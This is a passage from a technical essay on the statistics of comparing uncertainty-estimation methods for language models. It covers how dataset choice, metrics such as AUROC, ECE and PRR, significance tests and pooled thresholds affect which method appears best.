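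A dataset's influence share describes how closely its scores follow the final means. A reader who wants to know whether a winner depends on one dataset needs a leave-one-out test, which shows what the result would have been without that dataset.

### Calibration error gives HotpotQA most of the influence

Replacing AUROC with expected calibration error (ECE), for which lower is better, changes the shares completely:

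| Dataset | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Influence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 13.5 (Inverse-Entropy) | 36.1 (SEU) | 75% |
| TriviaQA | 8.7 (Inverse-Entropy) | 15.9 (SEU) | 27% |
| CoQA | 7.8 (SelfCheckGPT) | 19.6 (Ecc) | −2% |

Inverse-Entropy has the best mean ECE, at 12.0, although it ranks last by mean AUROC. Without HotpotQA, SPUQ would have the best mean ECE, at 9.2, followed by SelfCheckGPT at 10.0, while Inverse-Entropy would have 11.3. Inverse-Entropy would stay first if either of the other datasets were left out instead.

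Wang and Zhang attribute the high ECE on HotpotQA to difficult questions and overconfident models. The formula for ECE shows why the combination is so costly. Gaps in different bins can cancel in the overall average but not in the ECE, so

$$\text{ECE} \ge \big|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\big|$$

Qwen3-4B answers about 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so a method whose confidence averages 80% on those questions must have an ECE of at least 54. SEU's ECE for this model and dataset is 55.3. Underconfidence can account for at most 26 of those points, because confidence can't fall below zero, so more than half of the error must come from overconfidence.

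On CoQA, GPT-5-mini gets about 95% of the questions right, so overconfidence can add at most about five points to ECE, while underconfidence can add far more. Ecc's ECE of 23.0 must therefore come mostly from underconfidence. Yet Ecc has the third-best ECE on HotpotQA, where low confidence is an advantage. Across the eleven methods, ECE on the two datasets correlates at −0.50, which is why CoQA has a slightly negative share even though its scores vary more than TriviaQA's.

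A method can therefore get the best mean ECE by doing well on the dataset with the most wrong answers. Comparisons between models need similar caution. Wang and Zhang observe that better-performing models generally have better ECE and Brier scores, and add that this may largely reflect higher accuracy.

### How other metrics depend on accuracy

Metrics that use only the order of the scores are unaffected by confidence that is too high or too low overall. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers generally prefer metrics without a fixed cut-off because these metrics allow more robust comparisons across models and datasets. Some of them still depend heavily on how many answers are wrong.

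The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is the simplest case. If a model's accuracy is *a*, rejecting answers at random leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the area is *a*. A perfect method rejects all the wrong answers first. After it has rejected a share *r* of the answers, accuracy is *a*/(1 − *r*), until it reaches 1 at *r* = 1 − *a*. For a large dataset the area is then

$$\text{AUARC}_{\text{perfect}} = \int_0^{1-a}\frac{a}{1-r}\,dr + a = a - a\ln a$$

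Another metric, AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. With wrong answers as the target, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flags. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the error rate, and perfect scores give 1. The table compares the two metrics at different levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy | AUARC, random | AUARC, perfect | Gap | AUPRC, random | AUPRC, perfect | Gap |
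|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

At 95% accuracy, a random method has a higher AUARC than a perfect method has at 26%. The gap between random and perfect also shrinks to 0.05 at that accuracy, so methods can hardly differ. A dataset like CoQA would therefore have little influence on an average of AUARC values, whereas AUPRC leaves the most room for differences where errors are rare. Two researchers could average over the same datasets with equal weights and still have opposite kinds of dataset dominate the mean, only because they chose different metrics.

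One proposed correction subtracts the score of a perfect method. *Excess-AURC* does this with the area under the error curve, which is one minus AUARC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports that several studies have found the result still depends on accuracy. The table shows this dependence for random scores, where the excess is the gap between random and perfect, which is 0.35 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%.

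The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for accuracy by dividing by the gap between the results for perfect and random uncertainty scores. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), which measures uncertainty in systems of several models, uses PRR for this reason and describes it as independent of base accuracy. Accuracy doesn't change PRR's two fixed points, 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. Between those points, dividing by a small gap magnifies the effect of individual answers.

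Take a cell with 500 answers and suppose that the most confident answer is correct and the answer halfway down the ranking is wrong. Swapping their two marks makes the following difference:

| Wrong answers out of 500 | Fall in PRR | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (about as many as GPT-5-mini on CoQA) | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 370 (about as many as Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA) | 0.03 | 0.005 |

With 22 errors, this one swap could move a method from a good PRR to a mediocre one, partly because PRR gives extra weight to the most confident answers. With no errors, neither metric is defined.

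Within a single dataset, AUROC and PRR usually rank methods similarly. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) cites rank correlations between the two of 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.96 on the science questions of SciQ and 0.98 on TriviaQA. Their averages across datasets can still disagree, because datasets where the methods' scores are more spread out have more influence on the mean, and these may not be the same datasets for both metrics.

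AUROC depends on which questions the model gets wrong, but not directly on the error rate. Including every wrong answer twice would double the number of errors but leave the AUROC unchanged, because each wrong answer would still outrank the same share of correct ones. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are obvious guesses with higher uncertainty than any correct answer, and the other half are confident misconceptions that a method can't distinguish from correct answers. The AUROC is then 0.75. If the dataset's creators had filtered out the questions that led to obvious guesses, it would be 0.50 for the same method and model.

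In *Why Don't You Know?*, adding ambiguous questions to the single-answer ones lowers the AUROC of all 16 methods for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic density has the highest AUROC on single-answer questions (0.872), but EigV has the highest on all three question types together (0.788). A low AUROC can therefore reflect a dataset's mix of questions as much as the quality of the methods.

### Choosing and duplicating datasets

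Adding a dataset that closely resembles an existing one works like doubling the existing one's weight. If Wang and Zhang's comparison had included a second trivia dataset with the same results as TriviaQA, SPUQ would have had the highest mean of the eleven methods, at 78.27 against 78.26 for SelfCheckGPT. The mean would still have weighted all four datasets equally, but half of the total weight would have gone to trivia. A second trivia dataset would be a plausible addition, since NQ-Open and PopQA also test factual recall and often appear in such comparisons.

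Duplicating a dataset raises its influence on the mean by more than it raises its weight. If three uncorrelated datasets have equal variance, each has one third of the weight and one third of the influence. Adding an exact copy of one gives the pair half of the weight but two thirds of the influence, because the two copies always move the mean in the same direction.

Variables that are correlated but not identical can have a similar effect to exact copies. In another version of the dean's problem, Paruolo and colleagues give publications, teaching and administration equal variances but let the last two correlate at 0.7. Teaching and administration then have a combined influence share of 77%, although their combined weight is 67%, and publications have the remaining 23%. Three recall datasets and one reading dataset could produce the same kind of imbalance in a comparison of uncertainty methods,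 even if each dataset is a sensible choice on its own.

Larger collections of tasks don't necessarily solve the problem. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 language models on subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings. Dehghani and colleagues also point out that averaging favours well-rounded models, because one poor result can move a model that is excellent elsewhere well down the ranking. SPUQ's result on CoQA has roughly this effect, which is fair only if users need a method that works on all three kinds of question.

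The choice of datasets, like the choice of a judge, can favour a method even when researchers act in good faith. Someone who develops a method for factual questions will naturally test it on several factual datasets.

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much these choices can change the ranking of methods. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. Combining nine selections of datasets, two metrics, four ways of handling missing results and four ways of aggregating scores gave 288 rankings. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one ranking, and the other, a baseline that used no information about the individual patients, reached third. Ten methods came last or nearly last in at least one ranking.

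A researcher could find a combination that favors a particular method without searching all 288. When Nießl and colleagues started from the original study's settings and changed one choice at a time to improve each method's rank, eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank. Eleven needed changes to no more than two of the four choices.

The choice of metric and datasets made the most difference, while the aggregation rule usually mattered less. Changing the datasets altered the rankings less with the C-index than with a version of the Brier score. The C-index, like AUROC, measures only order, while this version of the Brier score also measures calibration.

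## Whether a gap between two means is larger than chance

SelfCheckGPT's mean AUROC is 0.10 points higher than Deg's, but both means come from one sample of 500 questions per dataset, and another sample would have given slightly different means. Whether the gap is larger than chance depends on where a reader wants to apply the result. Testing more questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA would help show whether SelfCheckGPT would still score higher than Deg on new questions from those datasets. Finding out whether it would do so on datasets that Wang and Zhang did not test requires testing more datasets.

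Researchers often don't check whether a gap is larger than chance. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that 54% of 1,875 biomedical studies comparing predictive models did not clearly report a statistical test or a confidence interval for the comparison. Wang and Zhang also report no error bars.

### The standard error of one AUROC

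The standard error is roughly how far a score would typically move if the researchers drew a new set of questions. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUROC, *A*, and the numbers of wrong and correct answers, *n*<sub>w</sub> and *n*<sub>r</sub>:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_r}$$

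*Q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that two random wrong answers both get a higher uncertainty score than one random correct answer. *Q*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that one random wrong answer gets a higher score than two random correct ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them from the AUROC alone:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here is the calculation for two of SelfCheckGPT's cells, each with 500 questions. Wang and Zhang don't report how many errors these AUROC values are based on, so the error counts are estimates from the accuracies they report for similar prompts.

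| | CoQA, GPT-5-mini | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 27 | 370 |
| Correct answers | 473 | 130 |
| AUROC | 0.736 | 0.798 |
| *Q*<sub>1</sub> | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| *Q*<sub>2</sub> | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Standard error | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.63–0.85 | 0.76–0.84 |

The CoQA score is almost three times as uncertain, although both cells have the same number of questions. Nearly all of its uncertainty comes from having only 27 wrong answers. Even with unlimited additional correct answers, the standard error would fall only from 0.056 to 0.055. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many wrong answers, and GPT-5-mini would have to answer about 2,000 CoQA questions to produce that many.

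The approximation assumes that scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones. If the opposite were true, the standard errors would be about 0.041 for the CoQA cell and 0.025 for the HotpotQA cell, so the CoQA score would still be much less certain.

### The standard error of the mean

The unweighted mean counts these two cells equally. If the twelve SelfCheckGPT cells are independent, applying the formula to all of them, with similar estimates of the error counts, gives their mean a standard error of about 1.0 point on the 100-point scale. CoQA contributes almost 60% of the variance, TriviaQA about 30% and HotpotQA about 12%. Giving precise cells more weight would reduce the standard error, but the ranking would then depend mostly on HotpotQA.

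The cells are not independent, because all four models answer the same 500 questions per dataset. If a question has a misleading wording or a faulty reference answer, it may distort the scores for several models at once. Suppose that the errors in the four AUROC values have equal variance σ² and that any two of them correlate at *r*. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,(1+3r)$$

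If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, testing four models reduces the sampling error only as much as testing 1.6 independent ones. If the errors were perfectly correlated, testing four models would reduce it no more than testing one, and the standard error of SelfCheckGPT's mean would be almost 2 points.

Zeng and colleagues show that tests that treat dependent results as independent can report far too many false differences. They compared pairs of models with equal expected performance, so a valid test should have found a difference in at most 5% of cases. After one round of ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on ten parts of the same data in turn, the usual tests found a difference in about 19% of cases. After 30 rounds on the same data, that rose to 77%, because the tests counted every repetition as new evidence.

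Errors within a dataset can be related, because a model that misreads a CoQA passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for accuracy that allow for such groups. They were three times as large as the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. If Wang and Zhang's CoQA sample includes several questions from the same conversations, 0.056 is probably too low.

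### Comparing methods on the same answers

The standard error of one method's score says little about the gap between two methods tested on the same answers. A sample with unusually obvious mistakes raises both scores, and most of that luck cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this by using the correlation *r* between the two AUROC values:

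$$\text{SE}_{A-B}^2 = \text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B$$

The standard error of the gap between SelfCheckGPT and Deg depends heavily on the correlation, *r*. This table shows that standard error, in points, for different values of *r*, assuming that both methods have the same standard error and that the twelve cells are independent.

| Correlation between the methods | GPT-5-mini on CoQA (gap of 1.87) | Mean of twelve cells (gap of 0.10) |
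|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A small gap can be statistically significant when two methods score nearly every answer alike. In a medical example from *pROC*, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) smoothed one ROC curve in several ways and tested whether its AUROC had changed. A fall of 1.5 points had a p-value of 0.0000006, while a fall of 5.1 points had one of 0.0006. The smaller fall had the lower p-value because its curve was more closely correlated with the original.

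DeLong's test, which Robin and colleagues include in their software, estimates the correlation from the individual answers. For each wrong answer, it calculates the share of correct answers with a lower uncertainty score, and for each correct answer, the share of wrong answers with a higher one. A tie counts as half. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC.

Take the six answers from the first worked example, and add a second method that differs from semantic entropy only in scoring E slightly higher than D instead of tying them:

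| Answer | Judge's mark | Share, semantic entropy | Share, second method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | correct | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| D | correct | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| B | wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| E | wrong | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| F | wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.72 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for the second method. To get the variance of the gap, the test takes the variance of the differences among the wrong answers and divides it by their number, does the same for the correct answers, and adds the two results. The standard error of the gap is 0.08. If the two scores had come from separate sets of answers, it would have been 0.35. (Six answers are far too few for a real test, which relies on a large-sample approximation.)

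A bootstrap can do the same for the whole mean. The researcher draws 500 questions at random, with replacement, from each dataset's 500, then computes the twelve AUROC values, both means and the gap between them from the new sample. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval.

Each repetition must use the same drawn questions for every method and all four models. This keeps the comparison between methods paired and preserves the dependence between models. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) compares a larger and a smaller model using the same drawn examples for both. If questions come in groups, such as CoQA conversations, the researcher should draw whole groups.

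The bootstrap also works for methods that choose their own answers, because they are still tested on the same questions. DeLong's test doesn't apply to these methods, since one may answer a question correctly and another incorrectly. The bootstrap would be the right way to check SteerConf's 0.11-point lead over the averaged version of VPD.

Neither procedure covers every source of error. Both keep the judge's marks fixed, for instance, and so leave out the variation between judges.

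### The gap between SelfCheckGPT and Deg

For the 0.10-point gap to be significant at the 5% level, its standard error would have to be about 0.05 or less. If each mean has a standard error of 1.0, the correlation between the two means would have to be above 0.998. Wang and Zhang's table doesn't give the correlation, but one that high is implausible, since the methods' scores differ by more than a point in eight of the twelve cells. SelfCheckGPT does better in seven cells and Deg in five, and the gaps range from 1.87 points in SelfCheckGPT's favour to 1.69 in Deg's.

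As another rough check, the standard deviation of these gaps is 1.25 points. If the cells were independent, the mean gap would have a standard error of 0.36 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 0.9. That interval includes zero, so the published numbers give no good reason to prefer either method.

More questions would help only slowly. If the correlation is 0.95 and SelfCheckGPT really is 0.10 points better, an advantage few developers would care about, an 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 35,000 questions per dataset.

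Ou and colleagues also tested both methods, and their results mostly favour Deg. When models answered directly, Deg had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of four small models and three tasks. Its lead on TriviaQA ranged from 0.3 points for the 3B Llama model to 4.9 for Qwen3-1.7B, and each score had a reported margin of about 0.6. The tasks and prompts differ from Wang and Zhang's, so these results don't prove that Deg is better in their setting, but they are another reason not to rely on SelfCheckGPT's first place.

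Determining exactly whether the gap is larger than chance on Wang and Zhang's questions would require each answer's mark and the score each method gave it. Anyone with this data could run the bootstrap in minutes. The table can't show whether the methods misrank the same answers, how many answers tie, or which questions are difficult for several models.

The same bootstrap could count how often each of the eleven methods comes first. This would be more informative than testing only SelfCheckGPT against Deg, since SelfCheckGPT stands out only because it happened to come first. Eleven methods form 55 pairs, so if all the methods were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce two or three false discoveries on average. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals for many models and datasets without correcting for multiple comparisons, and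 appropriately calls the intervals exploratory.

Some gaps are too large to attribute to chance. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a trained uncertainty method's AUROC had a 95% interval of 0.847 to 0.879 on 1,953 examples, while the best of the other methods tested on the full set had an interval of 0.624 to 0.673. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that much smaller differences, of about 0.001 between variants of a method, could reverse depending on how the AUROC values were combined.

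### Testing the order on new datasets

Even a perfectly measured gap on three datasets may not carry over to a fourth. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, treats this as a separate problem, in which the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of questions in them.

With three datasets, simple tests can't reach significance at the 5% level. If two methods are equally good, the chance that one of them wins on all three datasets is 2/2³, or 25%. This chance falls below 5% only with six or more datasets. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) applies similar reasoning to its comparison of methods across eight models, noting that the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008, which requires the same method to win on all eight.

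For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the *k* methods on each of *N* datasets and asks whether their average ranks *R*<sub>j</sub> differ more than random rankings would:

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

For the eleven sampling-based methods on three datasets, the test gives 15.3, below the 18.3 needed for significance at the 5% level, so it can't reject the possibility that all eleven are equally good. A less conservative version that Demšar also describes gives 2.07, which is also below its threshold of 2.35. Both thresholds are approximate, since Demšar advises using the formula above with more than ten datasets.

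If the Friedman test does find a difference, the Nemenyi test shows which pairs of methods differ. Two methods count as different if their average ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

*q* grows with the number of methods to allow for the number of pairs compared. For eleven methods it is 3.22, which gives a critical difference of 8.7 ranks with three datasets. The widest gap in the table is 6.7, between SelfCheckGPT and the two methods with the worst average rank, semantic entropy and SEU. The largest possible gap is 10, so a pair of methods could pass the test only if one were nearly always first and the other nearly always last.

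Choosing one method in advance and comparing only the others with it lowers the threshold to 7.6, which is still too high. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* studies more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs, but the comparison would still use only three datasets.

The twelve cells contain only three datasets, each used four times. If the cells were treated as twelve separate datasets, the critical difference would fall to 4.4 ranks, the Friedman test would give a p-value below 0.001, and both Deg and SelfCheckGPT would come out significantly better than semantic entropy. This apparent significance would come partly from counting the same questions repeatedly.

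### Objections to these tests

Even with more datasets, the Nemenyi test often has little power. Demšar's example compares four versions of a decision-tree method on 14 datasets. The Friedman test finds a difference, but the widest gap is 1.18 ranks, below the critical difference of 1.25, so the Nemenyi test can't identify any pair that differs.

Critics also question whether the Friedman test is useful. Two distinct methods almost never perform exactly equally well, so with enough datasets the test will detect a difference, however trivial. A developer usually wants to know how much better one method is than another, and can estimate this without first testing whether all eleven perform equally well.

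The Friedman test compares ranks, so it can count a tiny gap as much as a large one. It also doesn't account for how uncertain each score is. Demšar assumes that the scores on each dataset are reliable, which is doubtful for a cell with 27 errors.

Demšar prefers ranks partly because averages can mix scores that aren't comparable and let one extreme result dominate. Those concerns are reasonable, but a rank test is still uninformative with three datasets.

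### Random-effects models

A random-effects model estimates the size of the gap and how much it varies between datasets. For two methods, the gap on dataset *d* is

$$\Delta_d = \delta + u_d + e_d$$

Here δ is the average gap over all datasets of the relevant kind, *u*<sub>d</sub> is this dataset's true gap minus that average, and *e*<sub>d</sub> is the error from having only 500 questions. A fuller version would add similar terms for models.

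In the simplest analysis, the observed gaps on the three datasets serve as the data, and their standard deviation reflects both kinds of variation. The 95% interval for δ is the mean gap plus or minus 4.30 standard errors. The multiplier would be about 2 with many datasets, but it is much higher here because three gaps give only a poor estimate of their own spread. These are SelfCheckGPT's leads over three other methods:

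| Compared with | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Mean gap | 95% interval for the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | −0.12 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| SPUQ | −2.14 | 0.78 | 3.46 | 0.70 | −6.3 to 7.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.44 | 2.18 | 2.95 | 2.19 | 0.3 to 4.1 |

SelfCheckGPT's gap with SPUQ is seven times as large as its gap with Deg, but the interval is more than ten times as wide because the better method differs from dataset to dataset. Three datasets are too few to tell whether SelfCheckGPT or SPUQ would do better on average on other datasets.

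Semantic entropy is the only method in the table whose interval excludes zero. The model detects this difference, which the Nemenyi test did not, because it uses the size of the gaps and assumes that they follow a normal distribution. But the interval would include zero after a correction for 55 comparisons. It also describes an average over many datasets. For a single new dataset, the corresponding range is −1.6 to 6.0, so semantic entropy could still be the better method there.

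The model's estimate of the variation between datasets is its least reliable part. For SPUQ, the gaps have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but with only three gaps, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 18 points. The estimate can also be too low by chance, which is probably part of the reason the interval for Deg is narrow. Its three gaps lie within half a point of one another, although the gaps in the individual cells vary by more than three points. A Bayesian version can add an assumption about how much gaps usually vary, but with three datasets this assumption would largely determine the result.

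The model also treats the datasets as a random sample from a larger collection, but researchers did not choose TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA at random. Nießl and colleagues note that researchers usually seem to choose the number of datasets for practical reasons, such as availability and the computation required, and that many studies don't report how they selected them. They recommend setting the selection criteria before running the comparison. If a study stated its criteria, such as all public English question-answering datasets with short answers and no supporting passage, readers would at least know which new datasets the interval is meant to cover.

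## Per-dataset averages and systems that use one threshold

An AUROC for TriviaQA compares wrong TriviaQA answers only with correct TriviaQA answers, and averaging it with the AUROCs for other datasets adds no comparisons between datasets. Many deployed systems need such comparisons. For example, an assistant that receives both trivia questions and questions about documents may withhold every answer whose uncertainty is above a single cut-off. This works well only if a given score means roughly the same thing for both kinds of question.

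Suppose that a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, getting 90% and 30% right, and that two invented methods give these uncertainty scores:

| | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Method X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Method Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Method X separates right from wrong perfectly within each dataset, so its mean AUROC is 1.00. But no single cut-off works well. A cut-off of 0.55 lets through all 70 wrong answers to hard questions, and one of 0.15 withholds the 90 correct answers to easy questions. Its pooled AUROC, computed over all 200 answers, is 0.34, which is worse than guessing.

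Pooling has the opposite fault, because it can give a high AUROC to a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. Method Y gives every answer in a dataset the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50 on both datasets. Its pooled AUROC is 0.81 because it gives the hard dataset the higher uncertainty score, and most of the wrong answers come from that dataset.

### Pairs within and between datasets

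Write *W*<sub>d</sub> for the number of wrong answers in dataset *d*, *R*<sub>e</sub> for the number of correct answers in dataset *e*, and *W* and *R* for the totals. The pooled AUROC is then a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{d}\sum_{e}\frac{W_d\,R_e}{W R}\,A_{d,e}$$

Here *A*<sub>d,e</sub> is the probability that a random wrong answer from *d* gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct answer from *e*, with ties counting half. When *d* and *e* are the same dataset, this is the ordinary AUROC. For Method Y, the parts are:

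| Wrong answer from | Correct answer from | Pairs | Share of pairs | *A*<sub>d,e</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Easy | 6,300 | 66% | 1.00 |
| Hard | Hard | 2,100 | 22% | 0.50 |
| Easy | Easy | 900 | 9% | 0.50 |
| Easy | Hard | 300 | 3% | 0.00 |

The formula comes from research on fairness, where the groups are people. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its AUROC was similar within each group, at 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among White defendants. But when the model compared a White defendant who reoffended with a Black defendant who did not, it gave the White defendant the higher risk score only 60% of the time. When the Black defendant was the one who reoffended, it ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness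 through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the two-group version of the formula with the pair counts written out.

In Wang and Zhang's comparison, most possible pairs are between datasets. The table uses each model's accuracy with a step-by-step prompt. The last column gives the pooled AUROC of a score like Method Y's that is highest for every HotpotQA answer, lower for every TriviaQA answer and lowest for every CoQA answer.

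| Model | Pairs within a dataset | Pairs between datasets | Pooled AUROC from the dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 74% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B | 26% | 74% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 72% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29% | 71% | 0.75 |

The published AUROC values therefore leave out almost three quarters of the pairs that a single cut-off would have to separate. For Qwen3-4B, wrong HotpotQA answers paired with correct CoQA answers make up 27% of all pairs, slightly more than all within-dataset pairs combined.

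The last column also shows how pooled scores can mislead. For GPT-5-mini, semantic entropy averages 0.72 over the three datasets, so a pooled score of 0.75 might look like an improvement. But a method could reach 0.75 by using only the dataset each question came from, without examining any answers. A pooled AUROC therefore needs to be compared with the score that the dataset labels alone would get.

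A similar problem can arise within one dataset if the scores come from several separately trained detectors. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports both an average over parts of the data and a pooled AUROC. On its long-text questions, the Gated Hybrid method has the best average, 0.731, but its pooled AUROC is 0.688, below another method's 0.728. The drop is probably due to the detectors scoring on slightly different scales.

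### When each kind of pair matters

Within-dataset pairs are enough if the system only chooses among answers of one kind. A law firm whose staff check the most doubtful tenth of its assistant's answers about contracts doesn't need to know how the uncertainty scores for those answers compare with scores for trivia. The same is true of a system that can recognise each question's type and has a separate cut-off for each type, and Method X would be ideal there.

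Between-dataset pairs matter when different kinds of question share a limited resource, such as calls to a stronger model, because it is then useful to recognise the hard kinds. Withholding every answer that Method Y scores at 0.6 raises the accuracy of the remaining answers from 60% to 90%. But a developer who already knows which questions are hard could get the same result with a simple rule instead of an uncertainty method.

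In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this kind of mixed stream. They trained a BERT model, small by current standards, on the reading dataset SQuAD, then gave it an equal mix of questions from SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model's probabilities were too high on questions from the other datasets relative to those from SQuAD. With a single cut-off that kept accuracy at 80%, the system could answer only 48% of the questions.

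They then trained a small classifier to predict errors from the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data mixed SQuAD with an unfamiliar dataset other than the one used in the test. This raised the share of questions answered to 56%, compared with 54% for a classifier trained on SQuAD alone. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%.

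### Moving a threshold from one dataset to another

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured what happens when a developer chooses a cut-off on one dataset and uses it on another. They tested 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and the 16 that don't need internal states on GPT-4o-mini. For each target between 0% and 100%, they used 500 questions to find the cut-off that would catch that share of the wrong answers. They then applied it to 1,000 test questions and recorded how far the share caught, called the recall, was from the target. The average recall error is

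$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|$$

where *r*\* is the target, *r* the recall on the test questions, and 𝓡 the set of targets, in steps of 0.1 percentage points. These are the errors for seven methods on Llama-3-8B, averaged over five runs. Natural Questions consists of real users' factual questions.

| Method | TriviaQA to TriviaQA | Natural Questions to TriviaQA | GSM8K to TriviaQA | TriviaQA to GSM8K |
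|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Ecc | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Deg | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| EigV | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.260 |
| Eigenscore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | 0.275 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.216 |

When the cut-off is both chosen and tested on TriviaQA questions, most of the errors are close to what sampling alone would produce. That is about 0.03 on average, with 150 wrong answers for choosing the cut-off and 300 in the test. Stated confidence still misses its targets, probably because models tend to state a few round numbers, so no cut-off can hit most of the targets.

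For Deg, EigV and Ecc, a cut-off chosen on Natural Questions works as well as one chosen on TriviaQA. But a cut-off chosen on GSM8K's mathematics problems misses by 17 to 19 points for Deg and EigV. Only semantic entropy, MARS (which weights tokens by their importance to the answer), Ecc and a variant of Ecc stay below 0.10 in every test on both models.

This is a different ranking from the one that mean AUROC gives. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, Deg beats semantic entropy by two points, but here its error after a move from mathematics to trivia is more than twice as large. (The two studies use different versions of semantic entropy, and Bakman and colleagues' version needs token probabilities.)

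Training on all the datasets doesn't guarantee a common scale either. LARS, a small model that scores answers, was trained on thousands of examples from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and GSM8K. On GPT-4o-mini, its error was still 0.289 when a cut-off chosen on GSM8K was applied to TriviaQA, and 0.395 in the other direction.

These numbers measure only the share of wrong answers caught. A threshold could hit that target exactly and still withhold far more correct answers on the new dataset, so a reliable threshold needs more than a low recall error.

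Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They studied eight small models on 14 datasets, with each model passing its least certain questions to a larger one. For two of the better uncertainty methods, they set the cut-offs using 13 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. They plotted accuracy against the share of questions passed on, and the curves closely matched those from cut-offs set on the remaining dataset itself.

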